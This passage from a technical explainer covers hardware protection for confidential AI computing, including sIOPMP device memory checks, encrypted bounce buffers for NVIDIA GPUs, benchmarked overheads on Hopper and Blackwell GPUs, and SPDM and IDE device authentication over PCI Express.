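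When several entries cover the same address, the lowest-numbered one applies. If entry 0 denies access to an address and entry 1 allows reading it, the device cannot read it. Trusted firmware can use a low-numbered entry to protect a confidential VM's memory and let the operating system manage the higher-numbered entries.

Regions can be smaller than a page, so a device can have access to a short packet without having access to the rest of the page. But the entries occupy hardware registers, which are limited in number. This version of IOPMP supports only 64 source IDs, too few for a server whose cards each provide many virtual functions. TrustZone, an older Arm design, has at most 16 regions and distinguishes only two kinds of device, secure and normal.

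More entries also make the hardware slower. The simplest circuit checks them in priority order within one clock cycle, so a longer list needs a slower clock. A modern DMA controller can split one transfer across up to 1,024 buffers, and each may need an entry.

### sIOPMP: more devices and more regions

Feng and colleagues designed sIOPMP (scalable IOPMP) to overcome these limits without returning to page tables. They argue that AMD's RMP and Arm's granule checks inherit two weaknesses from the IOMMU: permissions apply only to whole pages, and invalidation is slow.

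The first change is a faster checker. It compares entries in pairs, then compares the winners, and so on. With 1,024 entries, this takes 10 rounds instead of more than 1,000 comparisons in sequence. The checker also spreads the work over two or three clock cycles and starts on the next request before finishing the previous one. Each request takes slightly longer, but the number of requests per second barely changes.

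The second change removes the limit on the number of devices. The hardware holds the entries for busy ("hot") devices, and a protected part of main memory holds those for rarely used ("cold") devices. When a cold device sends a request, the checker interrupts the processor, and trusted firmware loads that device's entries. A small lookup table links device numbers to the hardware's source IDs, so the firmware can reclassify a cold device as hot when it becomes busy.

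While a list of regions is changing, a device might briefly be able to use both its old and new regions. sIOPMP prevents this by blocking that device's requests until the change is complete, while letting other devices continue.

The researchers built a prototype with Chipyard, a tool for generating RISC-V chips, and tested it in simulation and on reprogrammable chips. Their hardware could run at clock speeds of up to 60 MHz.

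| Checker | Most entries at 60 MHz | Result with 1,024 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Original IOPMP | 128 | Could not meet the timing requirements |
| Two stages | 256 | 10 MHz |
| Two stages with paired comparison | 512 | Slightly below 60 MHz |
| Three stages with paired comparison | More than 1,024 | 60 MHz |

The test of worst-case delay used 64 requests that could not overlap. Reads took 1,510 cycles with a single-stage checker. With two stages, they took 1,575 cycles in the version that returns a bus error for forbidden requests and 1,634 in the version that blanks the data. Writes took 1,081 cycles with one stage and 1,175 or 1,189 with two. When two devices read at once and their requests could overlap, the second stage reduced throughput by only about 2%, from 5.18 to 5.08 bytes per cycle. Tests that included writes showed no loss.

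Updates were also quick. Blocking a device took 35 cycles and changing each entry took about 14, so an update of 64 entries took 909 cycles in total. That is well below the 2,548 cycles that Rajapaksha and colleagues measured for one IOMMU invalidation, though the processors are too different for an exact comparison.

For network traffic, Feng and colleagues compared each method with an unprotected baseline:

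| Protection | Loss of network throughput |
|---|---|
| sIOPMP | Less than 3% |
| IOMMU with strict invalidation, one processor core | 25–38% |
| IOMMU with strict invalidation, several cores | 20–27% |
| Bounce buffers in a confidential VM | 23–24% |

These figures come from different systems. The IOMMU results are from a real Intel server, while sIOPMP ran on a simulated RISC-V machine and was imitated on the Intel server by software that added the delays measured in the prototype. The software version could also work alongside an IOMMU, with the IOMMU invalidating old translations in batches and sIOPMP withdrawing access immediately. This improved throughput by 19% over the IOMMU alone. In a separate test with Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, sIOPMP worsened neither throughput nor response times.

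A device can lose throughput if the firmware wrongly classifies it as cold. Loading eight entries took 341 cycles. When the researchers treated a busy device as cold and a second device sent one request for every ten from the busy device, the busy device lost 85% of its throughput, compared with none when it was classified correctly.

The hardware overhead was small. With 512 entries, paired comparison reduced the extra logic from 17.3% to 1.2% of the reprogrammable chip's lookup tables (its basic logic blocks). A version with more than 1,024 entries needed 1.9% more logic and storage elements.

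The sIOPMP paper's case against AMD's RMP is weaker than its case for sIOPMP. The paper estimates, without measuring it, that RMP checks would reduce throughput by more than 20% if the system invalidated an entry each time a driver finished with a buffer. A guest that reuses the same shared buffers doesn't need to change their ownership after every transfer. sIOPMP's benefits for AI are also uncertain. The prototype's design included a deep-learning accelerator, but the reported tests cover DMA, network traffic and Memcached. Because GPUs make fewer and larger transfers, they would probably gain less from quick updates than network cards do.

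### The device the guest wants

SEV-SNP's check blocks even a device that the guest has chosen. If the hypervisor is honest and the confidential VM has chosen 01:00.1 to read the prompt, the GPU sends the same request as in the attack above, and the IOMMU blocks it. SGX also blocks all devices, as do TDX and CCA without their later extensions for trusted devices.

sIOPMP is more flexible, because the firmware can give a protected program its own device and let it choose which memory the device may use. But it identifies the device only by number. It doesn't establish whether an external card is genuine or encrypt the link to it, and Feng and colleagues regard the standards for trusted devices as a separate part of the solution.

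On AMD processors, all DMA in guests with encrypted memory must use shared memory, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption* page. The guest therefore still needs a bounce buffer to send the prompt to the GPU.

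## Bounce buffers: how they work and what they cost AI workloads

Because the host can read a bounce buffer, the guest must encrypt the user's prompt before copying it there. With a confidential NVIDIA GPU, the driver in the guest encrypts the prompt, and the GPU decrypts it after fetching it. Encryption causes only a small part of the slowdown. Most of the lost performance comes from GPUs waiting for commands, copies and each other, and software changes can recover much of it.

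### A transfer step by step

When the guest's driver starts the GPU, it opens an SPDM session with the GPU's firmware, and the two sides agree on a secret from which they derive encryption keys. The H100, a GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, has eight logical copy engines, which manage data transfers into and out of the GPU. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, each engine has four keys, with one pair for applications, one key for each direction of transfer, and another pair for the operating system.

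Suppose the prompt is on the guest's private page 0x12345, as before.

1. The driver encrypts the prompt with AES-GCM, a method that also produces an authentication tag, a short code that reveals any later change to the data.
2. It writes the ciphertext and the tag to a buffer in shared memory.
3. It sends the GPU a protected command to fetch them.
4. A copy engine reads the buffer by DMA. The processor's ownership check allows this because the page is shared.
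5. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the prompt and stores it in a protected region of the GPU's own memory.

Results return through the same steps in reverse. A hypervisor that reads the buffer gets only ciphertext, and if it changes a byte, the tag no longer matches. The hypervisor can't replay an old message either. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that each encryption uses a 96-bit number that changes with every message. The receiver keeps its own count, so an old message fails the check.

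Inside the H100 and NVIDIA's other large data-centre GPUs, the data is in plaintext and a firewall keeps the host out of the protected region, so computation runs at almost full speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured matrix multiplication on a B300, a newer Blackwell-generation GPU, at 99.8% of its normal rate. A test of the GPU's memory reached only 91%.

The protection around the transfers has gaps. *Blueprint* reports that, in experiments on an H100, the driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but left the message headers and queue positions readable. A hostile host could use these to see when the driver issued commands, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. For transfers through the same processor, timing also revealed some information about their size. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. They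 could not fully check the path that carries weights and prompts, because the relevant parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs, are closed source.

### Linux's bounce buffer and NVIDIA's

Linux has a generic bounce buffer called SWIOTLB. It copies data between private and shared memory for devices that cannot access the original buffer, and leaves encryption to other software.

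NVIDIA's driver manages its own buffers and does its own encryption, though accounts of this differ. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, give SWIOTLB as an example of the staging area for GPU data. But when Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced SWIOTLB in a running guest, they saw disk and network traffic but no GPU traffic. They then copied 8.25 GiB from the GPU and recorded 17,505 calls to the decryption library, which handled 8.44 GiB in pieces of about 517 KB. The trace is direct evidence that GPU data does not pass through SWIOTLB, at least for the driver version they used.

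In 2018, Volos, Vaswani and Bruno proposed building this protection into the GPU. Their design, Graviton, changed the GPU's command processor to support protected copies and secure commands. They could only emulate the change because NVIDIA's hardware was closed to them. NVIDIA later released the first commercial version of confidential GPU computing with Hopper.

### Measuring the overhead on Blackwell

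Asad and Grunseid used one server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, also from the Blackwell generation. They ran each workload twice on the same GPUs and disks, once in a confidential VM under Intel TDX with the GPU's confidential mode on, and once in an ordinary VM with that mode off. The difference between the runs therefore includes overhead from both TDX and the GPU's protections. They did not measure attestation or startup time.

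They also restarted the machine before each measurement, because earlier programs could leave a GPU in a slow state. One early run without these controls suggested a 16% loss for a workload that really loses 2%. Their company, Confidential.ai, sells confidential inference and so has an interest in reporting small losses.

| Workload | GPUs | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Serving Qwen3-8B with unpatched software | 1 | 34–39% less throughput |
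| Serving Qwen2.5-72B with patched software | 1 | Under 1% less throughput |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 with patched software | 8 | About 3% less throughput |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 with patched software | 4 | About 1.5% less throughput |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model in bf16, a 16-bit number format | 8 | 13% more time per step |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% more time per step |

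A mixture-of-experts model, such as MiniMax-M2.7, uses only some of its weights for each token. All these tests used SGLang, a program that serves language models to many users at once.

The overhead comes from copies over PCI Express, the encrypted path for commands, and the links between GPUs. Each source has a different remedy, so the overhead percentage for one workload is a poor predictor of another's.

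### Copies over PCI Express

Large copies ran at about 10 gigabytes per second in each direction on the B200. At that rate, the 140 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example take about 14 seconds to load, compared with under 3 seconds at the 51.6 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured without protection.

Adding processor threads did not help. The current software uses about one core at a time to do the encryption for each GPU. A single core doing nothing else could encrypt up to 13.9 gigabytes per second.

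| Threads copying to the GPU | Rate (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 10.2 |
| 8 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 5.4 |

Small copies are much less efficient. A 4 KB copy ran at 0.13 gigabytes per second, or about 31 microseconds in total, of which encryption took only about 3. A 64 KB copy took about 35 microseconds, so copies smaller than that all take nearly the same time.

The paper also gives a second, much lower rate for copies to the GPU, 3.5 gigabytes per second, and does not explain the difference. The type of memory may be one reason. Programs often "pin" memory, which fixes it in place so that a GPU can read it directly. In confidential mode the GPU can't do that, and pinning can make copies slower. Verma and Drean measured copies to a B300:

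| Memory | Unprotected (gigabytes per second) | Confidential (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned | 55.7 | 4–11 |
| Ordinary | 19.2 | 15.0 |

The rate of 3.5 gigabytes per second was reported with an unprotected rate of 51.6, which suggests pinned memory. But 10 gigabytes per second is also in the range for pinned memory, so the test program must matter too. Yin and Wang measured 11.5 to 11.7 gigabytes per second in one test on an RTX Pro 6000, another Blackwell GPU, and 4.9 to 5.0 in a different test on the same platform. The number of GPUs could be a third factor, because Asad and Grunseid report the lower rate alongside their four-GPU tests. The published details aren't enough to determine which of these factors explains the difference.

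A program can also get around the limit of one core by opening several CUDA contexts, which are its working sessions on a GPU. Asad and Grunseid tested threads within a single context. Yin and Wang found that adding contexts did increase the rate, from about 5 gigabytes per second with one to about 35 with 24. However, contexts are slow to set up. Creating eight took 5.2 seconds, and closing them took another 3.9.

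Yin and Wang used this result to speed up model loading. The default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B (59 GiB) onto a confidential B300, or about 0.2 gigabytes per second. This is far below the link's capacity, so the loader was a large part of the problem. A version that prepared eight contexts in advance and copied through them in parallel took 8.4 seconds. They ran all these loaders in confidential mode, so the figures don't isolate how much of the original delay the protections caused.

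Once the weights are on the GPU, bulk copies matter mainly when the serving software moves the key-value cache to main memory and back. The 3.3-gigabyte cache from the earlier example takes about a third of a second to restore at 10 gigabytes per second. In Yin and Wang's test, which repeatedly restored a 1.1 GiB cache, the wait for the first new token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Much of that wait came from how the software scheduled its copies.

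### Copies that keep the GPU waiting

A language model generates text in steps, and each step produces one token for every active request. After each step, the serving program copies the new tokens from the GPU. Normally the copy runs in the background while the program prepares the next step. In confidential mode, the call that starts the copy doesn't return until the data has arrived, so the program can't prepare the next step during that time and the GPU runs out of work.

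The copy may contain only a few hundred bytes, but the wait recurs at every step. With 64 simultaneous requests, Asad and Grunseid saw the throughput of Qwen3-8B fall from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%, and power use fell from 687 to 543 watts because the GPU was idle more often.

NVIDIA's patch for SGLang moves the wait to a separate thread so the main program can continue. In one single-GPU test, it reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed. With the patch, Qwen2.5-72B lost at most 0.6% of its throughput with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. In ten further tests with different prompt and output lengths, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

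The 34–39% figure comes from a model with 8 billion parameters and the under-1% figure from one with 72 billion, so the two are not directly comparable. A larger model takes longer over each step, so the same delay is a smaller share of the total time. The single-GPU time per token is better evidence that the patch works.

Yin and Wang found the same problem in vLLM, another widely used serving program. Their profile of a B300 put almost the entire slowdown in 1,138 small copies, each 44 times slower than normal. But when they changed the code to combine the copies or reuse their buffers, the time per token barely moved. Turning off vLLM's asynchronous scheduling, which tries to overlap copies with other work, made a much larger difference:

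| Scheduling in vLLM | Unprotected (tokens per second) | Confidential (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous (the default) | 4,522 | 3,550 |
| Synchronous | 4,153 | 4,104 |

Confidential computing makes the server about 1% slower when both modes use synchronous scheduling, but the confidential server is 9% slower than an unprotected server on its fastest setting. The 9% figure is the relevant one for an operator deciding whether to turn on the protections, since an unprotected server would use the faster setting.

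Synchronous scheduling also cut the wait in the cache test from 935 to 413 milliseconds, close to the unprotected 405.

### The encrypted command path

The CPU starts each GPU program, called a kernel, by submitting a command. One step of a language model can involve hundreds or thousands of kernels. Without protection, the GPU reads the commands directly from the host's memory. In confidential mode, the driver has to protect each command, and the GPU has to check or decrypt it before executing it.

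Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission without protection and 15.7 with it. Waiting for the GPU to finish took the same time in both modes. They attribute the extra 12 microseconds or so to encrypted messages to the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. The *Blueprint* study suggests that commands take a different route on the H100. There, the GPU System Processor exchanges messages only with the operating-system part of the driver, and a separate security processor probably handles commands from applications.

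From this, Asad and Grunseid derive a simple formula:

overhead per step = number of submissions × 12 microseconds

They tested it with vLLM running Qwen3.5-9B and serving eight requests at a time. Throughput was 1,772 tokens per second without protection and 1,179 with it. Each step produces eight tokens, so a step took 8 ÷ 1,772 = 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 8 ÷ 1,179 = 6.79 milliseconds with it, a difference of 2.28 milliseconds. With 185 submissions per step, the formula gives 185 × 12 = 2,220 microseconds, or 2.2 milliseconds.

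This close match is weaker evidence than it seems. The authors calculated about 185 submissions from the measured delay, then noted that this equals the number of pieces into which vLLM divides a step.

Their synthetic test program is a stricter check because the number of submissions is known in advance. It imitates a language model with 181 kernel launches per step. In "eager" mode, the processor submits each kernel separately. Alternatively, it can use a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of kernels that starts with a single command.

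| Test | Submissions per step | Predicted overhead | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, partly recorded as graphs | About 185 | 2.2 ms | 2.28 ms |
| Test program, eager mode | 181 | 2.2 ms | 3.7 ms |
| Test program, one graph | 1 | 0.01 ms | 0.09 ms |

The formula accounts for only about 60% of the overhead in eager mode. Lost overlap between the processor and the GPU can't explain all of the rest. The GPU's work takes about 2.5 milliseconds, and 181 protected submissions at 15.7 microseconds each take another 2.8. Even if the GPU did nothing during the submissions, the step would take 5.3 milliseconds, but it actually took 6.4.

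Submissions in that test must therefore have taken longer than they did in isolation. The measured overhead comes to 20.5 microseconds per submission. Verma and Drean found a similar difference on the B300, where a launch took 7.4 microseconds without protection and 26 with it. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a minimum, and measured about 31 microseconds per launch when the confidential VM had all eight GPUs.

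The formula is still useful for deciding what to change. Recording the whole step as one graph reduced the test program's slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Serving more requests at once also helps, because each step does more work for the same number of submissions. Asad and Grunseid expect vLLM's overhead to fall from 50% of the unprotected step time with eight requests to about 15% at typical production loads.

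### Links between GPUs

When a model is too large or too slow on one GPU, the software splits it across several. The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, without passing it through main memory. Hopper GPUs don't encrypt this traffic in confidential mode, so the host assigns all eight GPUs in the server and the switches between them to one confidential VM. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic, so several confidential VMs can use different groups of GPUs in the same server.

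On four B200 GPUs, encryption reduced direct-copy bandwidth by 11–12% when the copy engines moved the data and by about 18% when the GPU's computing cores moved it. Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10% for operations in which all the GPUs exchange results, but the rates they list imply 13% for one kind and 16% for another. The delay for a small write between GPUs rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

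Encryption probably doesn't cause most of that extra delay, because Verma and Drean measured nearly as much on Hopper, where NVLink traffic is in plaintext (9–13 microseconds per exchange), as on Blackwell (10–15). They suspect a fixed setup delay in NVIDIA's firmware. They also note that Blackwell's confidential mode turns off multicast, which normally lets the NVLink switches add up results from several GPUs. The switches can't do arithmetic on data they can't decrypt, so the GPUs have to do it.

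The performance loss depends on how the software divides the model. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the GPUs, which have to combine their partial results at each layer. In Asad and Grunseid's tests with two-way tensor parallelism in part of the model, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a different model and no tensor parallelism, the loss fell from 11% to 2% over the same range.

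The loss also shrinks as answers get longer, because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data while they process the prompt and much less for each token they generate. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, prompts of 1,024 tokens and 32 simultaneous requests, the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens. For answers of 2,048 tokens, repeated runs in two sessions gave losses of 2.8% and 3.6%. Four GPUs lost 1.5% and delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so the smaller group was the better choice for that model.

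Even with encrypted links, a guest must still trust the host to some extent. Yin and Wang note that host software configures the switches on the B300, and that a guest can't yet verify that software or the routes it sets.

### Why the Blackwell results differ

Other tests on Blackwell GPUs range from almost no loss to about half the throughput.

| Study | Workload | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|
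| NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* | Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs, patched SGLang, 4–256 simultaneous requests | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | Four models on a single B300, vLLM with default scheduling | 13–28% |
| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, unpatched vLLM, 1–32 simultaneous requests | 30–48% |

Much of the spread comes from whether NVIDIA or the researchers had adapted the software for confidential mode. Adapted versions produced the low figures, and unadapted versions produced the high ones. The sources of both sets of figures have a commercial interest in showing low overhead. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which runs AI models in confidential VMs but has still published much less flattering results.

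The overhead also depends on load. Yin and Wang found a loss of only 1.1% when requests arrived slowly enough to leave the GPU with idle time. In Verma and Drean's worst case, a single short request, the delay between tokens more than doubled.

Faster GPUs can lose a larger percentage of their performance, because the computation takes less time but the fixed delays stay the same. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, vLLM lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, although the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM.

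Training results vary in a similar way. Asad and Grunseid's dense model took 15.8 seconds per step instead of 13.95, which is the 13% in their results, or 12% less throughput. With 8-bit numbers, which shorten the computation but not the communication, the step took 24% longer. They attribute the whole overhead to encrypted communication between GPUs. Verma and Drean measured larger throughput losses on eight GPUs:

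| Training run | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B on H200 (Hopper) | 18.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B on B300 (Blackwell) | 21.0% | 29.7% |

LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, does less computation per step but needs much of the same coordination, so the overhead takes up a larger share of each step. NVLink encryption can't be the only cause of the losses, because they also occur on Hopper, which doesn't have it.

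### Two studies of the H100

Two studies measured the loss from confidential serving on a single H100. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a modest loss that shrank with larger batches and longer prompts. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a loss two to four times as large.

| | Chrapek and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
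|---|---|---|
| GPU | H100 NVL, 94 GB | H100, 80 GB |
| Cloud and processor | Microsoft Azure, AMD | Google Cloud, Intel with TDX |
| Models | Llama2 7B | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Method | Varied the batch size and prompt length | Fixed the request rate, then the number of simultaneous requests |
| Throughput loss | 4.4–7.5% | 15% and 17.5% at fixed rates; 10–17% with a fixed number of requests |

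Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% in their fixed-rate results, calculated as a percentage of confidential throughput. The table instead shows losses as a percentage of unprotected throughput, as most other studies do. For example, Mistral-7B's throughput fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, a loss of 15%.

The fixed-rate test probably overloaded the servers. A server that keeps up with its requests delivers the same throughput with or without protection, and only its response times change. In the other test, the confidential server running Qwen3-30B-A3B stopped gaining throughput at 32 simultaneous requests, while the unprotected server's throughput kept rising until about 40. A service sized from a low-load test could therefore run out of capacity sooner than expected. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point.

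The two studies differ in processor, cloud, models and load, so comparing them can't show which difference caused the gap. Both used rented machines and controlled for hardware less strictly than Asad and Grunseid did. Wang and colleagues did no low-level profiling, so their results don't separate slow copies from slow commands.

Tests on the H200, a related Hopper GPU, suggest that model size and software settings could explain much of it. Verma and Drean found an 8% loss for an 8-billion-parameter model and a 1% loss for a 70-billion-parameter one. Yin and Wang found an 11% loss with vLLM's asynchronous scheduling and about 1% without it.

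### Why network cards can't reach GPU memory

Large AI systems run across many machines. GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory without passing the data through the processor or main memory. In the release notes for its confidential-computing software, NVIDIA (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential mode.

The GPU's firewall blocks outside access to the protected memory region, and its copy engines encrypt whatever leaves that region with keys shared only with the guest's driver. The network card is untrusted and lacks those keys, so it can neither reach the data in GPU memory nor decrypt what the GPU sends out.

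The data has to take a longer route. The sending GPU encrypts it into a shared buffer, and the guest decrypts it in private memory. The guest then encrypts it again for the network and copies it to a second shared buffer, where the network card can fetch it. The receiving machine performs these steps in reverse.

Chrapek and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which data moved between confidential GPU machines at about 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 between unprotected ones. At those rates, moving the 3.3-gigabyte cache from the earlier example would take 1.1 seconds instead of 0.08. The slowdown particularly affects services that read prompts on one group of GPUs and generate answers on another, because they have to send the cache across the network for each request. Asad and Grunseid expect such services to be harder to run in confidential mode, but did not measure them.

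To restore the direct route, the guest would have to trust the network card as well as the GPU, so it would first have to verify each device's identity.

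## Authenticating the device and encrypting its link

The IOMMU uses the requester ID 01:00.1 to choose the table entry for a request, but the ID doesn't prove which device sent the request. Host software assigns bus numbers when the machine starts, so the ID identifies a position in the machine, not a particular card. If someone swaps the GPU for another card, the new card can get the same ID. A malicious card elsewhere can also write 01:00.1 into its packets, and Access Control Services catches only some of these forgeries.

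The manufacturer and model numbers in configuration space are no better as evidence, because a card can report false ones, as the Thunderclap device did.

Two standards fill this gap. With SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a device proves its identity with a cryptographic key and then opens an encrypted channel for control messages. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), an optional PCI Express feature, encrypts and authenticates the packets on the link. The IDE keys travel through the SPDM channel, so only the device that proved its identity receives them.

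Authenticating the device and encrypting its link cannot be left to the hypervisor. On the host, a trusted component called the host security manager (TSM) handles both tasks. On AMD machines the TSM is the AMD Secure Processor, and on Intel machines it is the TDX Module, the trusted software that manages confidential VMs. Its counterpart in the GPU is the device security manager (DSM).

### The SPDM exchange

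The industry association DMTF maintains the protocol, and DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines version 1.4. It is a series of requests and responses, which normally run in this order:

| Step | Requests from the host security manager | What the device returns |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES, NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS | The versions, features and algorithms it supports |
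| Certificates | GET_DIGESTS, GET_CERTIFICATE | Hashes of its certificate chains, then a full chain |
| Challenge | CHALLENGE | A signature that covers a fresh random value |
| Measurements | GET_MEASUREMENTS | Hashes or values that describe its firmware and configuration |
| Key exchange | KEY_EXCHANGE, FINISH | Its signed half of the exchange, then a confirmation |
| Encrypted session | Further control messages | Encrypted replies |

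The three negotiation requests must come first. They settle which hash function and signature method the two sides will use, and the security manager may store the answers to skip this step after a reset. The hashes in the second step also let the manager avoid fetching a certificate chain it already holds.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner. The manufacturer gives the device a private key during or after production, and a certificate chain links the matching public key to a root authority that the verifier trusts. In the simpler of two common arrangements, the last certificate in the chain contains the device's permanent public key. In the other, the device uses its permanent private key to sign further certificates that it creates. The device can derive the keys in those certificates partly from a measurement of its firmware, so changing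 the firmware produces new keys but leaves the permanent key the same.

Certificates are public, so a counterfeit card can copy a genuine GPU's whole chain. To detect this, the security manager challenges the device with a random value it has never used before, and the device signs the value with the private key that matches the last certificate in the chain. A counterfeit card without that key can't produce the signature, and it can't reuse a recorded one because that signature was made for a different value.

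The signature also covers the messages before it. Suppose the hypervisor deleted the strongest algorithms from the device's list to push both sides towards a weak one. The device would sign the list it sent, the security manager would check the signature against the list it received, and the check would fail.

Measurements describe what the device is running. Each is usually a hash of some firmware or configuration data, though a device may return the raw data instead. SPDM makes signing them optional, but an unsigned measurement sent outside an encrypted session provides little assurance when the hypervisor delivers it, because the hypervisor could alter it. The next section covers how to decide whether the measured firmware is acceptable.

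The key exchange gives both sides a shared secret without sending it. In classic Diffie–Hellman, the security manager picks a secret number *a* and sends g^a, where g is a public value. The arithmetic is done in a system where working backwards from g^a to *a* is impractical. The device picks its own secret number *b* and sends g^b. Both can now calculate g^(ab), but the hypervisor cannot, because it has seen only g^a and g^b.

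The hypervisor might try to replace the number each side sends with its own. But the device signs the messages it sent and received, including the number it was given, so the security manager would detect that its own number was missing. This signature authenticates the device just as the challenge does, so DMTF treats the two as equivalent.

By default, the exchange authenticates only the device. A hypervisor could open its own session with the GPU, and the GPU might not be able to distinguish it from the security manager unless the two sides use SPDM's optional mutual authentication. The hypervisor still wouldn't get the guest's secrets, because the security manager would have no session with that GPU and so couldn't verify it for the guest.

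An attacker could record all the traffic today and recover the Diffie–Hellman session secret years later with a large quantum computer. That would expose the IDE keys, and with them any recorded model weights. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) lists support for newer algorithms designed to resist quantum attacks, including ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures.

Products may implement only part of the SPDM standard. NVIDIA (2025) lists eight supported SPDM 1.1 commands for its network devices. These commands cover negotiation, certificates, the challenge and measurements, but not key exchange. A device with only these commands can authenticate itself but can't open the encrypted session needed to deliver IDE keys.

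SPDM adds little to startup time. Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023), in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, measured the setup at tens of milliseconds on a virtual device. A real GPU may differ, but even ten times that would be short compared with the 14 seconds needed to load 140 gigabytes of weights through a bounce buffer. They also sent a virtual hard drive's data through SPDM, and encryption slowed sequential reads and writes by several orders of magnitude. SPDM is therefore fine for control messages, but bulk data needs encryption in the link hardware.

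### Letting the host carry the messages

The security manager and the GPU usually have no private wire between them, so the untrusted host carries their messages. It uses Data Object Exchange (DOE), a mailbox in the device's configuration space. Host software writes a message into the mailbox a few bytes at a time, signals to the device that the message is complete, waits for the reply, and reads it. Each message starts with a short header that gives its length and its type, such as plain SPDM or encrypted SPDM.

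On an AMD machine, the exchange goes like this:

1. The host's driver asks the AMD Secure Processor to connect to the GPU.
2. The processor prepares an SPDM message and hands it to the driver, with a code for the kind of mailbox transaction it needs. In the Linux patch *crypto/ccp*, code 1 means plain SPDM and code 2 means encrypted SPDM.
3. The driver puts the message in the GPU's mailbox, collects the reply and returns it to the Secure Processor.
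4. The two repeat this until the processor has what it needs.

Intel's arrangement is similar. In *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026), a set of proposed Linux patches, the host passes messages through the mailbox while the TDX Module manages both SPDM and IDE.

The host can read the early messages because no encrypted session exists yet. These messages contain certificates, measurements and public keys, which don't need to be secret. Signatures cover them, so the host can't change them without being detected. Once the session is open, the host handles only ciphertext with an authentication code. It can still delay or discard any message, but then the GPU fails to connect.

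All of this depends on SPDM being secure against an attacker who controls every message. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2025) analysed SPDM 1.2 using Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol, and found a way to break authentication completely in the mode where the two sides start from a secret they already share. The attack worked on SPDM's reference software, and DMTF registered it with a severity of 9 out of 10. The paper also proves a corrected version secure in its model, and DMTF added the fix to the reference software and the standard. The broken mode doesn't use the certificate-based exchange above, but the flaw is a good reason to check which SPDM version and options a device uses.

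### Link streams and selective streams

IDE protects packets in streams, which are encrypted connections between two PCI Express ports. The host's end of a stream is usually a root port, the port on the processor where a PCI Express link begins.

A link stream connects the two ports at either end of a physical link. If a switch sits between the processor and the GPU, one link stream protects the link from the processor to the switch, and another protects the link from the switch to the GPU. The switch needs keys for both streams, and it decrypts and re-encrypts everything that passes through.

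A selective stream runs from the root port to the GPU. Solomon (2023) explains in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* that switches carry its packets unmodified and cannot decrypt them. Switches don't need keys, but they must support forwarding IDE packets from one port to another, so an older switch may rule out IDE for every device below it.

Selective streams suit confidential VMs better because they don't require the guest to trust the switches. TDISP generally uses selective streams, but it also allows a link stream for a GPU connected directly to the processor.

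One selective stream can serve a whole card, so in the running example, virtual functions 01:00.1 and 01:00.2 may share keys even though they belong to different customers. IDE then protects both from outsiders on the link, but the GPU and the host must isolate the two functions from each other.

### Installing the keys

Williams's *PCI/IDE*, another set of Linux patches, describes how to set up a stream. Software writes the stream's settings into registers in the configuration space of both ports, and the host security manager installs the keys.

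The manager sends the GPU its keys through the SPDM session, using the IDE key management protocol (IDE_KM). The manager also loads the matching keys into the root port by a route the hypervisor can't read. After both ends have their keys, enabling the stream puts it into its secure state.

Under Intel's TDX Connect, the trusted side writes the root port's registers, but AMD's SEV-TIO leaves this to host software. The hypervisor on an AMD machine can therefore misconfigure them, by accident or on purpose. This is safe only if the hardware never sends a confidential VM's packets outside the encrypted stream.

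PCI Express has three classes of packet. Posted requests, such as writes, need no reply. Non-posted requests, such as reads, require one, and completions are those replies. IDE gives each class its own key and counter in each direction, so a stream uses six keys at a time.

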